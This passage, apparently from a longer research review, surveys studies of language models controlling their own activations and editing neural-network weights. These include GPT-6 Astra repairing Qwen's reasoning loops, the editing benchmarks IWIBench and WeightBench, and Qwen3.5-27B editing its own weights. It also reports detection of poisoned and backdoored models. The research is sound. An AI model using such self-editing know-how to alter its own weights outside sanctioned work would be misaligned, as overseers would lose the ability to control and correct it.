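One of the directions separated moral from immoral sentences. The others were principal components, which are perpendicular directions ranked by how much of the variation in the activations each explains. Most of the components had no clear meaning. Models controlled the morality direction best, and they controlled high-ranking components better than low-ranking ones. Ji-An and colleagues conclude that models can report and control only a small part of their activation space.

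Explicit control was much stronger than implicit control, and both generally increased with depth and model size. When Llama-3.1-70B wrote its own sentences, it could sometimes push its activations along the morality direction beyond their normal range. But the control was imprecise, since prompts aimed at a high-ranking component usually shifted that component less than prompts aimed at other directions did.

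The reporting result is open to Singh and colleagues' objection, since a classifier that saw only the words did as well as the models. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem by altering the activations while keeping the text the same. The models' reports changed, so they didn't depend on the text alone, although the alteration could have affected the reports directly.

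Lindsey and Aoki et al. raise a similar objection to the control results. The examples show the model what kind of sentence gets each label, and a sentence about helping people produces morality-related activations whoever writes it. Even when the researchers supply the sentence, the model may be preparing to write a different one of the right kind. Lindsey acknowledges a similar weakness in the "aquariums" experiment, though there the prompt told the model to write only the sentence.

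Aoki and colleagues therefore removed the labelled examples. Four models repeated one fixed sentence for 50 turns and saw only a score after each turn. In 45 of 120 tests, the feedback had a statistically significant effect in the right direction on the activations or on the model's judgement of the sentence. But the effects were small, and 19 of the 45 came from one model, Qwen3-8B.

In *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the effect comes from the choice of sentence. On a scale where 100 points cover almost the whole normal range of a score, Gemma-4-31B moved its scores by 24 points in the requested direction when it wrote its own sentences, and Qwen3.5-27B moved its scores by 11. But each model moved other models' scores by similar amounts when it wrote sentences for them to process.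 Success at this task was therefore not evidence that a model has special access to its own activations, because another model could also learn which sentences scored well.

With a fixed sentence, seven of ten models showed no control. In the other three, the scores after instructions to raise and to lower them differed by 1.8, 1.1 and 0.4 points. Explaining in the prompt what the score measured made no difference for the two Qwen models among these three. A few models can therefore control an unnamed direction, but the effect is tiny compared with that of naming a concept.

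### Returning to the task under steering

In the experiments above, a person decided what the model should change, but *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) describes changes that nobody requested. The researchers asked five models to explain everyday and technical subjects while steering them towards an unrelated feature. Sometimes a model stopped partway, wrote something like "wait, that's not right", and started again with a better answer, although the steering stayed on.

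In one example, Llama-3.3-70B had to explain how to calculate a probability while a feature for body positions was active. It began by discussing standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote that it had made a mistake and explained probability. Another model scored the first attempt 0 out of 100 for relevance and the second 75, though the second still included an irrelevant law from optics.

Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers, and the new attempt was better in about half of these, or 3.8% of the total. The rate of successful restarts was below 1% in Llama-3.1-8B and three Gemma 2 models. There were no restarts in 7,892 unsteered answers. These figures exclude recoveries the model did not announce.

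McKenzie and colleagues also found 26 features in Llama-3.3-70B whose activity differed between answers that matched their questions and answers that did not. Setting these features to zero lowered the rate of successful restarts from 3.8% to 2.8%, while zeroing random features did not lower it. The features therefore contribute to the behavior, but most of it remained without them. About half were more active when the answer was off-topic and the other half were less active, so activity does not simply rise across the whole set when an answer is off-topic.

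The model seems to notice the problem mainly by reading its own text. When the researchers gave an unsteered copy the beginning of an off-topic answer as if the copy had written it, the copy restarted in 7.0–13.5% of cases, compared with 2–3% in matching steered runs. The off-topic text is enough to cause the restart, so the restart doesn't meet Lindsey's internality criterion.

It is less clear how the model stays on topic after correcting itself. The researchers compared 447 recoveries with new answers under the same steering. The new answers scored 8.7 for relevance on their own and 30.4 when they followed an on-topic opening, while the text after the model's corrections scored 54.5. Recent on-topic words therefore explain only about half of the improvement. The wording of the correction may account for the rest, or the model may be resisting the steering internally. The comparison may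 exaggerate the difference, because the researchers selected successful recoveries.

### Control without report

A person can raise an arm without knowing which neurons control the muscles. Similarly, a model can strengthen its representation of aquariums without being able to say which layers or directions are involved, because training has already linked the word to the right activations. The argument that self-editing requires introspection depends on the premise that a model must locate a state before it can change it, which is false for temporary states. The network might be said to locate the concept in some sense, as the nervous system selects the right muscles, but that doesn't give the model any information it could report.

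The two abilities also don't seem to go together across models. Llama-3.1-8B had the best overall control in Kowalski and colleagues' tests, but Hahami and colleagues found that a general push towards "yes" explained all its apparent success at yes/no detection. The comparison is rough because the two tasks were very different.

A model's ability to report its internal states and its ability to change them may share representations. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a set of representations called the J-space contained both the concepts a model could report and those it could hold in mind on request. Similar instructions did not change the model's other representations of the text it was reading. If traits such as flattery work the same way, a model that tries to think less flatteringly might change only the part of the trait it can report.

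Even if a model can control its activations without reporting them, someone still has to notice the trait and name it. In most of these experiments, the prompt specified the trait, so the model didn't have to do either. Llama-3.3-70B detected its own mistakes in some of the steered answers, but apparently by rereading them.

None of these changes persists in the weights. Ji-An and colleagues point out that human neurofeedback usually takes hours or days, long enough for connections between neurons to change, whereas their models learned only from the prompt. A model could save a note telling itself to be blunt, then read it at the start of every conversation. This would recreate the temporary state, but the flattery could return in any conversation without the note.

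## Finding and editing features in other networks by measurement

A model that edits another developer's network can't introspect on it and has to rely on tools. If it can still find a fault and repair it, introspection isn't necessary for locating a feature or writing a change. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known case. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model from another company, and asked it to make that model better at mathematics without gradient descent.

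### How GPT-6 Astra traced the reasoning loops

Qwen3.5-0.8B has a thinking mode, in which it writes out long reasoning before it answers. Its developers warn that it can get stuck in loops. On 93% of the problems in MATH-500, it kept writing until it reached the 32,768-token limit.

Astra could read and change the weights through Python. It also had practice problems and could ask for up to 50 runs of the model, each on as many as several hundred problems. Four researchers at UC San Diego, posting as ZhiW (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, note that the prompt mentioned looping as a possible problem but did not explain how to fix it. Their account and that of Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, give these steps:

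1. Astra read Qwen's answers to practice problems and confirmed that looping was a major obstacle.
2. It wrote a few short pairs of texts, one with repetition and one without.
3. It used the difference between their activations to get a direction u for looping.
4. It measured which parts of the network contributed most to this direction, and chose 64 MLP neurons in layer 15 and 64 in layer 19.
5. It changed what these neurons wrote along u, tested the result and adjusted the edit.

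This procedure is similar to the one described earlier for turning the name "exaggerated praise" into an edit. Each neuron writes to the residual stream through 1,024 weights, so the edit covered 2 × 64 × 1,024 = 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the model. *'Like gene editing for neural networks'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that finding this small edit took 158 conversational turns, 80 Python runs and 20.3 hours, including 4.7 hours of waiting through an outage.

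| Measure | Original model | Edited model |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| GSM8K | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval, a test of following instructions | 21.0% | 62.3% |
| MATH-500 answers that reached the token limit | 93.0% | 33.1% |

The edit used the formula for weakening a direction, with α = 6, which reverses and amplifies the neurons' signal along u. The change always lies along u, but its size depends on how strongly the neurons are writing along u, so ZhiW describes the edit as a form of activation steering whose strength varies with the input. Syed found that the neurons wrote 40–56% more along u when the model was looping than when it finished its answer, so the correction is larger during a loop.

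Syed's measurements also suggest why reversing the neurons' signal worked. On looping texts, the cosine similarity between the residual stream and u fell from 0.214 to 0.065 at layer 15 and from 0.244 to 0.099 at layer 19, so the total signal became weaker without changing sign. Other parts of the network probably write along u too, and the reversed signal cancels some of what they write.

### Objections to the result

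Thinking mode is off by default in Qwen3.5-0.8B. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) cites an independent re-run in which the unedited model, with thinking off and the same token limit, scored 44–52% on MATH-500. A user could therefore have had about the same score without the edit, by leaving thinking off. In Syed's tests with thinking off, Astra's edit did not help. The original model scored 41.0% and the edited one 37.2%, a difference that could be due to chance.

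Takehi and colleagues agree that the edit mainly lets the model finish answers it could already work out. They also tried the approach on Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, and Astra raised its score only from 6.8% to at most 7.7%. These results limit the claim that models can improve other models by editing weights. They do less to weaken the claim that models can find and repair a fault by measurement, because the loops were a real fault and the edit removed most of them.

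There is little evidence of how reliably Astra can do this. *Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) separates the experiments that Takehi and colleagues measured over many trials from those that rest on three or four correct answers. The looping repair belongs to the first group, but Astra made only one attempt at each budget of model runs. With 25 runs instead of 50, the MATH-500 score reached only 14.1%, and the IFEval score was 39.9%, lower than the 49.0% reached with 10 runs. A second attempt with 50 runs might have gone much worse or much better.

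Goedecke argues that a competent human researcher could have done the same thing by comparing looping and normal texts and trimming the weights that contributed most to the difference. That seems right, although a researcher might not have chosen to use short invented texts, as Astra did. ZhiW found that these texts gave a substantially more effective direction than Qwen's real answers.

Goedecke's objection counts against the idea that Astra has a new, superhuman sense for weights. It also supports tool-based inspection, because it implies that ordinary interpretability methods were enough and that a model could apply them by itself. These methods aren't limited to other networks, and Fan and colleagues had a model use similar ones on its own weights.

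However, the request and the hint about looping helped Astra with two of the five steps of a targeted edit, noticing and naming the fault. Astra confirmed the fault from Qwen's outputs, then located it, wrote the change and checked it.

### A smaller edit from gradient descent

Syed tested whether the repair needed a frontier model. Syed had Qwen3.5-0.8B answer a set of practice problems with thinking off, kept the correct answers, and rewrote them in thinking format. Syed then added up the size of each weight's gradient over these examples and trained only the weights with the largest totals.

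Training 140 weights raised the thinking-mode score on MATH-500 from 15.4% to 39.0%, with a limit of 4,096 tokens. A version with 1,398 weights reached about 40% after about two minutes of training on 50 examples, using one GPU. This method doesn't require introspection or an explanation of why the model loops, but someone still has to notice the looping and supply examples of finished answers.

Syed also trained randomly chosen weights. The score was only 16.3% with 1,398 of them, but 43.4% with 139,750. Gradient descent could therefore stop the loops by training almost any 0.016% of the model's weights, so a change that small isn't necessarily precise. This does not mean that Astra could have picked its weights at random, because it had no gradients to guide the changes.

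The two kinds of edit also have different effects. The table gives Syed's results with Astra's token limit of 32,768. An answer counts as correct only if it is finished. The combined edit adds 139,750 trained weights, at half strength, to Astra's edit.

| Edit | Answers finished | Finished answers that were correct | Overall score | Average tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra's edit | 67.8% | 76.8% | 52.1% | 21,966 |
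| Gradient edit, 1,398 weights | 87.6% | 52.2% | 45.7% | 6,861 |
| Combined edit | 91.8% | 67.8% | 62.2% | 11,523 |

Together, Astra's edit and the gradient edit score 62.2%, about 10 points above Astra's edit alone, so gradient descent had not simply found the same repair. That figure is for the half-strength version, which Syed chose from three strengths using the test problems themselves. It may therefore be slightly too high, but the quarter-strength version also reached 59.8%. Astra's edit allows long reasoning that is usually right if it ends, while the gradient edit makes the model stop early. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, Astra's edit alone scores only 6.7% and the gradient edit alone scores 39.5%.

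### Reading weights without running the network

Astra ran Qwen many times before it settled on an edit. Takehi and colleagues also report that Astra can tell what a network does from its weights alone, but the evidence comes from much smaller networks. Honnibal (2026) points out in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post* that Astra worked from raw numbers without tools in only three experiments, on networks of 17,000 to 172,000 weights. In one, it repaired a network that drives a simulated car. The car had failed in all 256 test episodes, and after a single edit to 3.5% of the weights it succeeded in all 1,024.

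In the experiment closest to the flattery habit, Astra had to say which of two small language models was sycophantic. It failed all four times when it had only the weights. When it could see the models' attention patterns on texts of its choice, it was right all three times, which would happen by chance one time in eight. The sample is tiny, but we would expect the failures if a disposition is hard to recognise until the model processes a text that triggers it.

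In a three-day project at the Alan Turing Institute, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) repeated several of the experiments. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* confirmed that Astra could name the game a small network had learned to play. Astra was right in all 12 trials, and its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the weights. But much of the information that identifies the game is in the first layer, where each weight belongs to a particular square of the board, and Goedecke made it visible to a human reader with a heatmap. On three new games, Astra could say where things were on the board but mostly missed how the games worked.

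Goworek and colleagues also gave Astra the weights of small language models as plain text. It picked out a model that had been poisoned during training in 10 of 10 runs, one poisoned by later training in 7 of 10, and a malicious adapter in 23 of 32 cases. Astra never found the trigger or described the malicious behavior. Reading weights from outside can thus have the same weakness as Qwen3-235B's reports of injected concepts, which were often right that something was unusual but misidentified it.

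*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) describes its model's reading of raw weights as "local arithmetic plus priors" and warns that an edit that improves a score may come from search rather than understanding. An editor can still use such an edit if the editor's tests cover everything the edit might have changed.

### Ten editing tasks with controls for damage

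The benchmark *IWIBench* (von Csefalvay, Doma and colleagues, November 2026) tests for unwanted changes more systematically. Ten editor configurations tried to change the behavior of Gemma 3 4B in ten ways. They had tools to read weights, write weights, run the model and inspect its computations on a given text, but they couldn't use gradients or run their own code. After an editor submitted its changes, the researchers compared the original and edited models on questions the editor had not seen.

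The score for each task rewards improvement and penalizes damage. If b is the share of target questions that the original model answers as required and e is the share for the edited model, then:

gain = max(0, (e − b) / (1 − b))

reward = gain × r

Here r is the share of the original model's correct control answers that stay correct after the edit. Suppose an edit raises success from 50% to 75%. It has closed half of the remaining gap, so the gain is 0.5. If 4% of the correct control answers are now wrong, r is 0.96 and the reward is 0.5 × 0.96 = 0.48. An edit that does nothing or makes the target behavior worse scores 0.

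The controls fall into three groups. General controls test arithmetic, facts and exact copying. Nearby controls test related answers that should stay the same, such as other facts about a person whose job has changed. Override controls check that the model still follows an explicit request, such as a request for English after an edit has made French the default.

GPT-6.1 Sol at medium reasoning effort had the best overall score. For each task, the table shows its mean reward and the highest mean reward of any configuration.

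| Task | Example | GPT-6.1 Sol | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give a word a new meaning | "Saffron" means a cube | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Use new labels | "Marble" for a negative review | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Avoid a word | "Canine" instead of "dog" | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Prefer a spelling | "Centre" instead of "center" | 0 | 0.33 |
| Change the default language | Answer in French | 0 | 0.64 |
| Answer in a structured format | Return a name in JSON, a data format | 0 | 0 |
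| Control the length of answers | 20–35 words | 0 | 0.11 |
| Update a fact | Canada's prime minister | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Withhold a fact | Italy's capital | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Resist false suggestions | Reject the claim that 26 + 52 = 75 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

GPT-6.1 Sol's overall score was 0.46, just ahead of Astra's 0.44 at low reasoning effort. The three open-weight editors scored between 0.01 and 0.05. Each figure in the table comes from only three episodes, some with very few target questions, so small differences mean little.

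The editors did best when the change concerned particular words. Astra's final edits all changed the matrix that stores a vector for each token. The row for "saffron" is easy to find there, so these tasks required less searching than Qwen's loops did. When Astra updated the name of Intel's chief executive, the answer changed from "Pat Gelsinger" to "Lipman", then to "Lip-Lip Ling" and finally to "Lip-Bu Tan". Astra was adjusting which token followed which, and acknowledged at the end that its edit could affect answers about earlier chief executives.

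No editor succeeded at structured output. In one episode, Astra got the edited model to return a practice answer in the right format. The test used different wording, and the model gave all 64 names correctly but none in the required format, because the edit had tied the format to the practice wording.

Resisting false suggestions is the task most like removing flattery, since the model has to stop agreeing with a user's confident mistake. Before editing, Gemma resisted the false suggestion on 98 of 192 questions, and the best edits closed about half of the remaining gap after the penalty for damage. The controls included correct suggestions, to catch edits that made the model disagree with everything. So an outside editor can weaken one part of sycophancy without seriously damaging the other abilities tested, though nobody has shown this for exaggerated praise.

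The damage penalty gives little weight to nearby answers and explicit requests. Each episode has 64 general controls, and on average about 76 controls of all kinds counted towards the score. If all 64 general controls counted, only about 12 tested nearby answers or explicit requests. An edit that spoiled all 12 would lose just 16% of its reward, so the researchers also report damage to these two kinds of control separately.

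### Writing a task into the weights

*Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Skianis and Likas, 2026) compares edits of this kind with ordinary training. The comparison uses in-context learning, in which a model works out a task from examples in its prompt. Earlier research found that the examples act largely by adding one direction, called a task vector, to the residual stream at the last token of the prompt.

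The main experiments covered six tasks, including antonyms, capital cities and adding 7 to a number. The editors had to make Qwen2.5-0.5B do each task with no examples in the prompt. They received the model's weights, sixteen examples and the exact format of the test prompt, and could run the model up to 50 times. Most of the editors mentioned task vectors by name, although nobody had told them about the idea.

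The usual solution starts with a measurement. The editor subtracts the activation without examples from the activation with them, which gives the task vector v. It then rewrites an MLP neuron to add v whenever the prompt has the right format. If k is a direction that detects the format, the neuron adds:

silu(αk·x) × (αk·x) × v / (α silu(α))

Silu is a standard function that is close to 0 for large negative inputs and close to its input for large positive ones. When k·x = 1, everything except v cancels, so the neuron adds exactly v. When k·x = 0.1 and α is large, it adds only about 1% of v, and when k·x = 0 it adds nothing. The neuron therefore has almost no effect on ordinary text. It consists of three vectors of 896 numbers, or 2,688 weights.

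| Method | Accuracy, finished runs | Accuracy, all runs | Typical number of weights changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 88.5% | 89.7% | 8,512 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 80.5% | 4.4 million |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 93.0% | 87.6% | 374,080 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.6% | 92.6% | 545,664 |
| Four kinds of fine-tuning | 86.5–88.2% | 86.5–88.2% | 4.4–494 million |
| Sixteen examples in the prompt | 89.3% | 89.3% | None |

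Finished edits matched fine-tuning, but the comparison favors the editors, because they already know what an antonym is and often wrote extra examples. When limited to the sixteen examples, Gemini reached 85.8% accuracy and Astra 81.0%, while Fable reached 79.5% in a smaller test. Only Gemini stayed close to fine-tuning under this limit. For self-editing, prior knowledge is a legitimate advantage, since an editor that can name a trait can also write examples of it.

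The edits had a bigger weakness: they depended on the wording of the prompt. With a question-and-answer format, the accuracy of Fable's edits fell to 13%, while the unedited model with examples kept 89% and one kind of fine-tuning kept 48%. The neuron's direction k detects the format rather than the task, so the neuron doesn't activate in another format. When the researchers told an editor that its edit would be tested on four wordings, average accuracy across them rose from 32% to 78%. On five further wordings it was only 20.9%, which is within the range for fine-tuned models. If a model removed flattery from its essay reviews in this way, the flattery could persist in any conversation that began differently.

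Skianis and Likas also checked whether the editors' explanations matched their edits. They took 47 edits that contained a readable structure of this kind and applied only that structure. In 37 of them, it kept at least 90% of the accuracy. In five others, most of the effect came from the rest of the edit, so finding a plausible mechanism in the weights does not prove that it causes the behavior. Small edits were also safer. None of the 44 that changed fewer than 100,000 weights noticeably harmed the model's ability to predict ordinary text, compared with 5 of the 14 that changed more than 10 million.

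A broader benchmark, *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026), tested agents on 42 tasks and concluded that they "cannot yet patch language models". The agents also couldn't tell an impossible edit from a hard one. Differences between the tasks may explain why this conflicts with Skianis and Likas's results. The model they edited could already do their main tasks when it saw examples. Qwen's loops were similar, since the model could solve many of the problems with thinking off. Both studies are evidence that editors can bring out abilities a model already has, and weaker evidence that they can add new ones.

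### Translating another model's activations into words

Editors can also get information about a network from a second model trained to describe its activations. In 2024, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced LatentQA, which trains a copy of a language model to take activations as input and answer questions about them. In 2025, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained such models on a wider range of tasks and called them activation oracles. Although their training included no activations from fine-tuned models, the oracles could recover facts and harmful tendencies that fine-tuning had added to a model, even when the text being processed contained no sign of them.

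An activation oracle could help name a disposition that the edited model does not report, but it would not help locate it. The oracle is usually a copy of the model it describes, and Li and colleagues found that explainers did worse on an unrelated model's activations. Like a model describing itself, an oracle can give a fluent but false description, so an editor should test the description by changing the activations before changing any weights.

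## A model that edited its own weights

A model that edits itself could in principle use introspection as well as tools, unlike GPT-6 Astra, which worked on another developer's network. Fan and colleagues gave four Qwen3.5 models, with 2, 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters, access to their own weights and asked them to improve at competition mathematics. Only the 27B model succeeded, and it used much the same methods as Astra.

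### The session

The opening message told the model that the weights were its own. It also reported how the model had done on 256 practice problems: how many answers were correct, how many ran out of tokens, and how many of those ended in repetition. The model could read every graded answer. In each turn, it wrote a few sentences of reasoning and took one action:

- **Code.** It could run Python up to 200 times to read its weights and write new values.
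- **Generate.** It could have the network answer practice problems with its original weights, its edited weights or both.
- **Read.** It could run the network on texts of its choice and get the activations back as data.

The model had a total of 20 forward passes for generating and reading, and each pass could cover hundreds of answers or texts. The program blocked gradients and optimizers, so the model had to decide on every change by reasoning. The program also blocked edits to the token vectors, the last normalisation and the output layer.

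An edit affected only the runs the model requested. The model doing the reasoning kept its original weights throughout the session, so it could learn an edit's effects only from test results.

The instructions also gave the model a general method, which was to start with its failed answers, look for the components responsible, try changes of several strengths, and keep an edit only if it helped on problems not used to choose it. Ready-made functions computed the formula W − αuuᵀW and the difference between two groups' average activations. The model chose the texts, layers and strengths itself, but it didn't invent the approach.

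### The paired test

A model samples its answers at random, so a small gain in accuracy can be luck. A paired test compares the edited and unedited model on the same problems with the same random seeds. Each answer gets a grade g of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. For m problems with n answers each, the test calculates:

dᵢ = (1/n) Σⱼ (gᵢⱼ with the edit − gᵢⱼ without it)

δ = (1/m) Σᵢ dᵢ

standard error = √( Σᵢ (dᵢ − δ)² / (m(m − 1)) )

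Here dᵢ is the change on problem i, and δ is the average change. The standard error estimates how far δ would typically vary with a different sample of problems. Suppose a model answers four problems twice each:

| Problem | Correct without the edit | Correct with the edit | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 | −0.5 |

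Accuracy rises from 50% to 75%, so δ is 0.25. The squared deviations from δ add up to 1.25, so the standard error is √(1.25/12) ≈ 0.32. The gain is smaller than its standard error, so this test provides almost no evidence that the edit helped. With 400 problems and the same spread of results, the standard error would be about 0.028, and a gain of 0.25 would very probably not be due to chance.

Using the same problems removes differences in difficulty from the comparison. Sharing seeds helps less than one might expect, because the software doesn't reproduce answers exactly. An unedited model run twice with the same seeds gives some different answers, so a single answer that changes from wrong to right doesn't show that the edit caused the change.

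### A small change at layer 8

In its first session, the 27B model found that its activations during one looping answer returned to almost the same state every 32 tokens. It used the difference between that answer and a finished one to edit ten matrices. The edit helped on ten looping problems that the model had picked but made almost no difference on a broader set of 30, and the model withdrew it.

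Tests in that session were slow because each answer could run to 16,384 tokens. For the next session, Fan and colleagues lowered the limit to 4,096, which allowed 15 paired tests instead of five. At this limit, 80.5% of the model's answers ran out of tokens, but 96% of its finished answers were correct. The model wrote, "my reasoning is sound but I'm too verbose". Anyone could have inferred this from the two percentages, even though it sounds like introspection.

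The model compared its activations on finished and unfinished answers and found a clear difference at layer 56. It first tried removing that difference from the layer's output matrices, then tried similar edits at layer 48. In most tests, the edits did harm. In one test, one answer changed from wrong to right and six from right to wrong.

It then guessed that the problem might start earlier in the network. At layer 8, it subtracted the average activation of 20 finished answers from that of 20 unfinished ones and scaled the resulting direction to length 1. It removed 5% of this direction from the layer's two output matrices, using the formula above with α = 0.05. Three paired tests showed gains of 3.3, 1.1 and 8.5 points, and the model submitted the edit.

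Fan and colleagues then tested the edit on 490 problems that no session had used, with eight answers to each and a limit of 16,384 tokens. Accuracy rose from 57.2% to 58.3%. Of the 3,920 pairs of answers, 289 were correct only with the edit and 247 only without it. The test, which the researchers had fixed in advance, gave a one-sided p-value of 0.038. A two-sided test, which also allows for the possibility that the edit did harm, would give about 0.08. This is fairly weak evidence for a very small gain.

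The model also may not have found the cause of its long answers. The answers that finished within 4,096 tokens were probably mostly to easier problems, so the direction may partly represent difficulty. Nobody tested whether weakening a random direction at layer 8 by 5% would have worked as well.

### Eight sessions with a stricter check

Fan and colleagues then ran eight more sessions, each starting from the original weights. Before the model could submit an edit, the program tested the edit on 256 reserved practice problems that the model couldn't see. The model then decided whether to submit or withdraw the edit. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on the reserved problems and on the 490 new ones.

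| Session | Edit | Reserved problems | New problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Added 3.0 to the time-step bias in 7 layers | +2.5 | +0.5 |
| 2 | Subtracted five times a measured direction from layer 63's output matrices | +6.6 | +4.0 |
| 3, 4 and 7 | None kept | Not tested | Withdrawn |
| 5 | Raised the log decay rate by 0.5 in layer 62 | +0.2 | Withdrawn |
| 6 | Lowered the log decay rate by 0.5 in 9 layers | +0.2 | Withdrawn |
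| 8 | Added 0.5 to the time-step bias in 48 layers | +2.5 | +6.6 |

The gains in sessions 2 and 8 are too large to be luck. The 95% interval for session 8 runs from 5.0 to 8.1 points. The small check predicted the size of the gain poorly, since sessions 1 and 8 had the same result on the reserved problems but very different results on the new ones. This may be partly because the check used the shorter token limit.

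The best edit, made in session 8, added the same number to the time-step bias in all 48 of the model's linear-attention layers (out of 64 layers in total), rather than targeting a localised feature. Linear attention keeps a fixed-size memory of the text so far and gradually forgets what it has read, and the time-step bias helps to set how fast it forgets. The model had to choose a type of weight, but not a particular layer or direction. According to the model, the change makes these layers forget faster, so long reasoning gets stuck less often.

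The edits worked by letting the model finish more answers. The share of answers that ran out of tokens fell from 33.6% to 26.1% in session 8 and to 28.8% in session 2. Accuracy on finished answers stayed at about 86% after each of these edits, calculated by dividing overall accuracy by the share of answers finished.

Yang, Wang and Bai (2026), in *Steering Out of the Loop*, found something similar in Astra's edit of Qwen3.5-0.8B. They tried eight changes to how the unedited model generates text, such as turning off thinking mode or penalizing repetition. On MATH-500 problems where the model had always run out of tokens, 97.7% of the edited model's correct answers were to problems that the unedited model could also solve with at least one of these changes. Turning off thinking mode recovered 93% of the total gain. We know of no such test on the 27B model, so a different setting might achieve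 the same gain there without any edit. As with Astra's edit, helping the model finish does fix a problem, but it isn't evidence that the model reasons better.

Fan and colleagues also stress that the accuracy of the model in use "only rises" over the eight sessions. This is weak evidence of continuing self-improvement, because the edits did not build on one another. The three submitted edits gained 0.5, 4.0 and 6.6 points, and three unrelated results would come in rising order one time in six.

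### Repairing a damaged copy

When an edit fails, it can be hard to tell whether the editor made a mistake or the fault has no simple repair. Fan and colleagues therefore created a fault that they knew an edit could fix. In a copy of the 27B model, they overwrote eight rows of the MLP output matrix in layer 30 with random noise 200 times as large as the matrix's usual values. The damaged copy solved none of its 64 starting problems. The editor was the undamaged model, which was told only that some of the copy's values were corrupted, as might happen in a hardware fault.

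1. The editor read the copy's activations, which grew from about 0.5 at the first layer to about 225 at the last. It concluded that the fault lay in the earliest layers. This was wrong, and its first edits failed.
2. It then compared the largest weight in each output matrix with the median weight, ignoring signs. In layer 30's MLP matrix, the largest weight was 1,397 times the median. In every other matrix the ratio was at most 162.
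3. It limited the weights in this matrix and layer 0 to five times the median, but more answers ran out of tokens.
4. It raised the limit to 15 times the median and applied it to layer 30's matrix and 19 output matrices in layers 0 to 10, because it still believed that the damage was widespread.
5. A paired test showed 26.7% accuracy with the edit and 0% without it. The editor submitted the edit.

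The researchers then tested the parts of this repair separately on 200 new problems.

| Version of the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Undamaged | 58.5% |
| Damaged, with only layer 30's matrix changed | 55.0% |
| Damaged, with the whole repair | 33.0% |
| Damaged, with only the other 19 matrices changed | 0.5% |
| Damaged | 0% |

The editor had found the right matrix, but its mistaken belief about the early layers led it to make extra changes that left the copy's score 22 points lower. Healthy matrices also contain some unusually large weights, and the extra changes probably shrank weights that the copy needed. The editor could have discovered this by testing layer 30's matrix alone. In the eight later sessions on the model's own weights, it had instructions to test the parts of an edit separately.

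After the repair, the eight rows were still essentially random, and their overall size was about ten times that of the original rows. This remaining noise appears to be harmless, because noise about twice as large in the same rows had not lowered accuracy in an earlier trial. The repair also raised accuracy on tasks the editor had not used, from 7.3% to 70.2% on six sets of problems with images. The undamaged model scored 84.3%.

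A healthy physician treating an ill twin would be a closer comparison for the model than the one Fan and colleagues use, a physician treating their own illness. The editor's own activations contained no trace of the damage, so it could not have learned about the fault through introspection. File access was not blocked in these sessions, but the researchers checked every code run and found that none had opened the original weights or the record of the damage.

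### Smaller models and the role of scale

The smaller models had the same tools and instructions. Each had one complete session on its own weights and one on a damaged copy of itself.

| Model | Code runs that failed | Paired tests | Result on its own weights | Result on a damaged copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 90% | 0 | No edit | No edit |
| 4B | 12% | 17 | Withdrew its edits | Stayed at 0% |
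| 9B | 37% | 18 | Fell from 47.5% to 0% | Stayed at 0% |
| 27B, 4,096-token session | 12% | 15 | Rose from 57.2% to 58.3% | Rose from 0% to 33.0% |

The failure rates and numbers of tests are from the sessions on the models' own weights. The 2B model described itself as "a text model without actual neural network weights" and never ran its network. The 4B model guessed at edits, such as adding random noise to its weights. In all 17 of its tests, the original model solved 40–50% of the problems and the edited one solved none, but the 4B model kept adding edits until the session ended. The 9B model tested its edits only on problems it already got wrong, so its tests could not reveal any loss of accuracy. It then submitted an edit that made it write garbled text.

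The 9B model printed a statistic that would have identified the fault in its damaged copy. The spread of values in the damaged matrix was about eight times that in any other matrix, but the model did not comment on this or recognise what it meant.

Fan and colleagues conclude that scale adds "the experiment around the edit rather than the edit itself". The 27B model also guessed wrong about both its own weights and the damaged copy, but it measured more, abandoned edits that failed and used the results to choose its next edit. These are general research skills. The larger model may also have better introspection, but nothing it did in the sessions required it.

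With so few sessions per size, we can't tell how much of the difference was due to luck. The comparison on the models' own weights also slightly favors the 27B model, because its successful sessions used the shorter token limit. When it had the same limit as the other models, it withdrew its edit.

*Self-WSP* shows that a much smaller model can improve its score if a program runs the experiments for it. The editor, Qwen3.5-0.8B, wrote no code and designed no tests. Further rounds of editing raised the best scores to 62.2% on GSM8K and 32.2% on MATH500.

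The small model showed little sign of knowing where to edit. When the program listed the model's weights in layer order, 62% of its valid edits fell in layer 0, the first on the list, compared with only 2.9% when the order was random. Its entire explanation for one edit was "The cost of one chair is $11", copied from a practice answer. Both this study and Fan and colleagues' account of scale suggest that good testing contributes more to a successful edit than an accurate idea of the fault.

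### The five steps without introspection

The table shows how the 27B model's sessions covered the five steps of a targeted edit.

| Step | Its own weights | The damaged copy |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | The program reported that many answers ran out of tokens | The instructions mentioned corrupted values |
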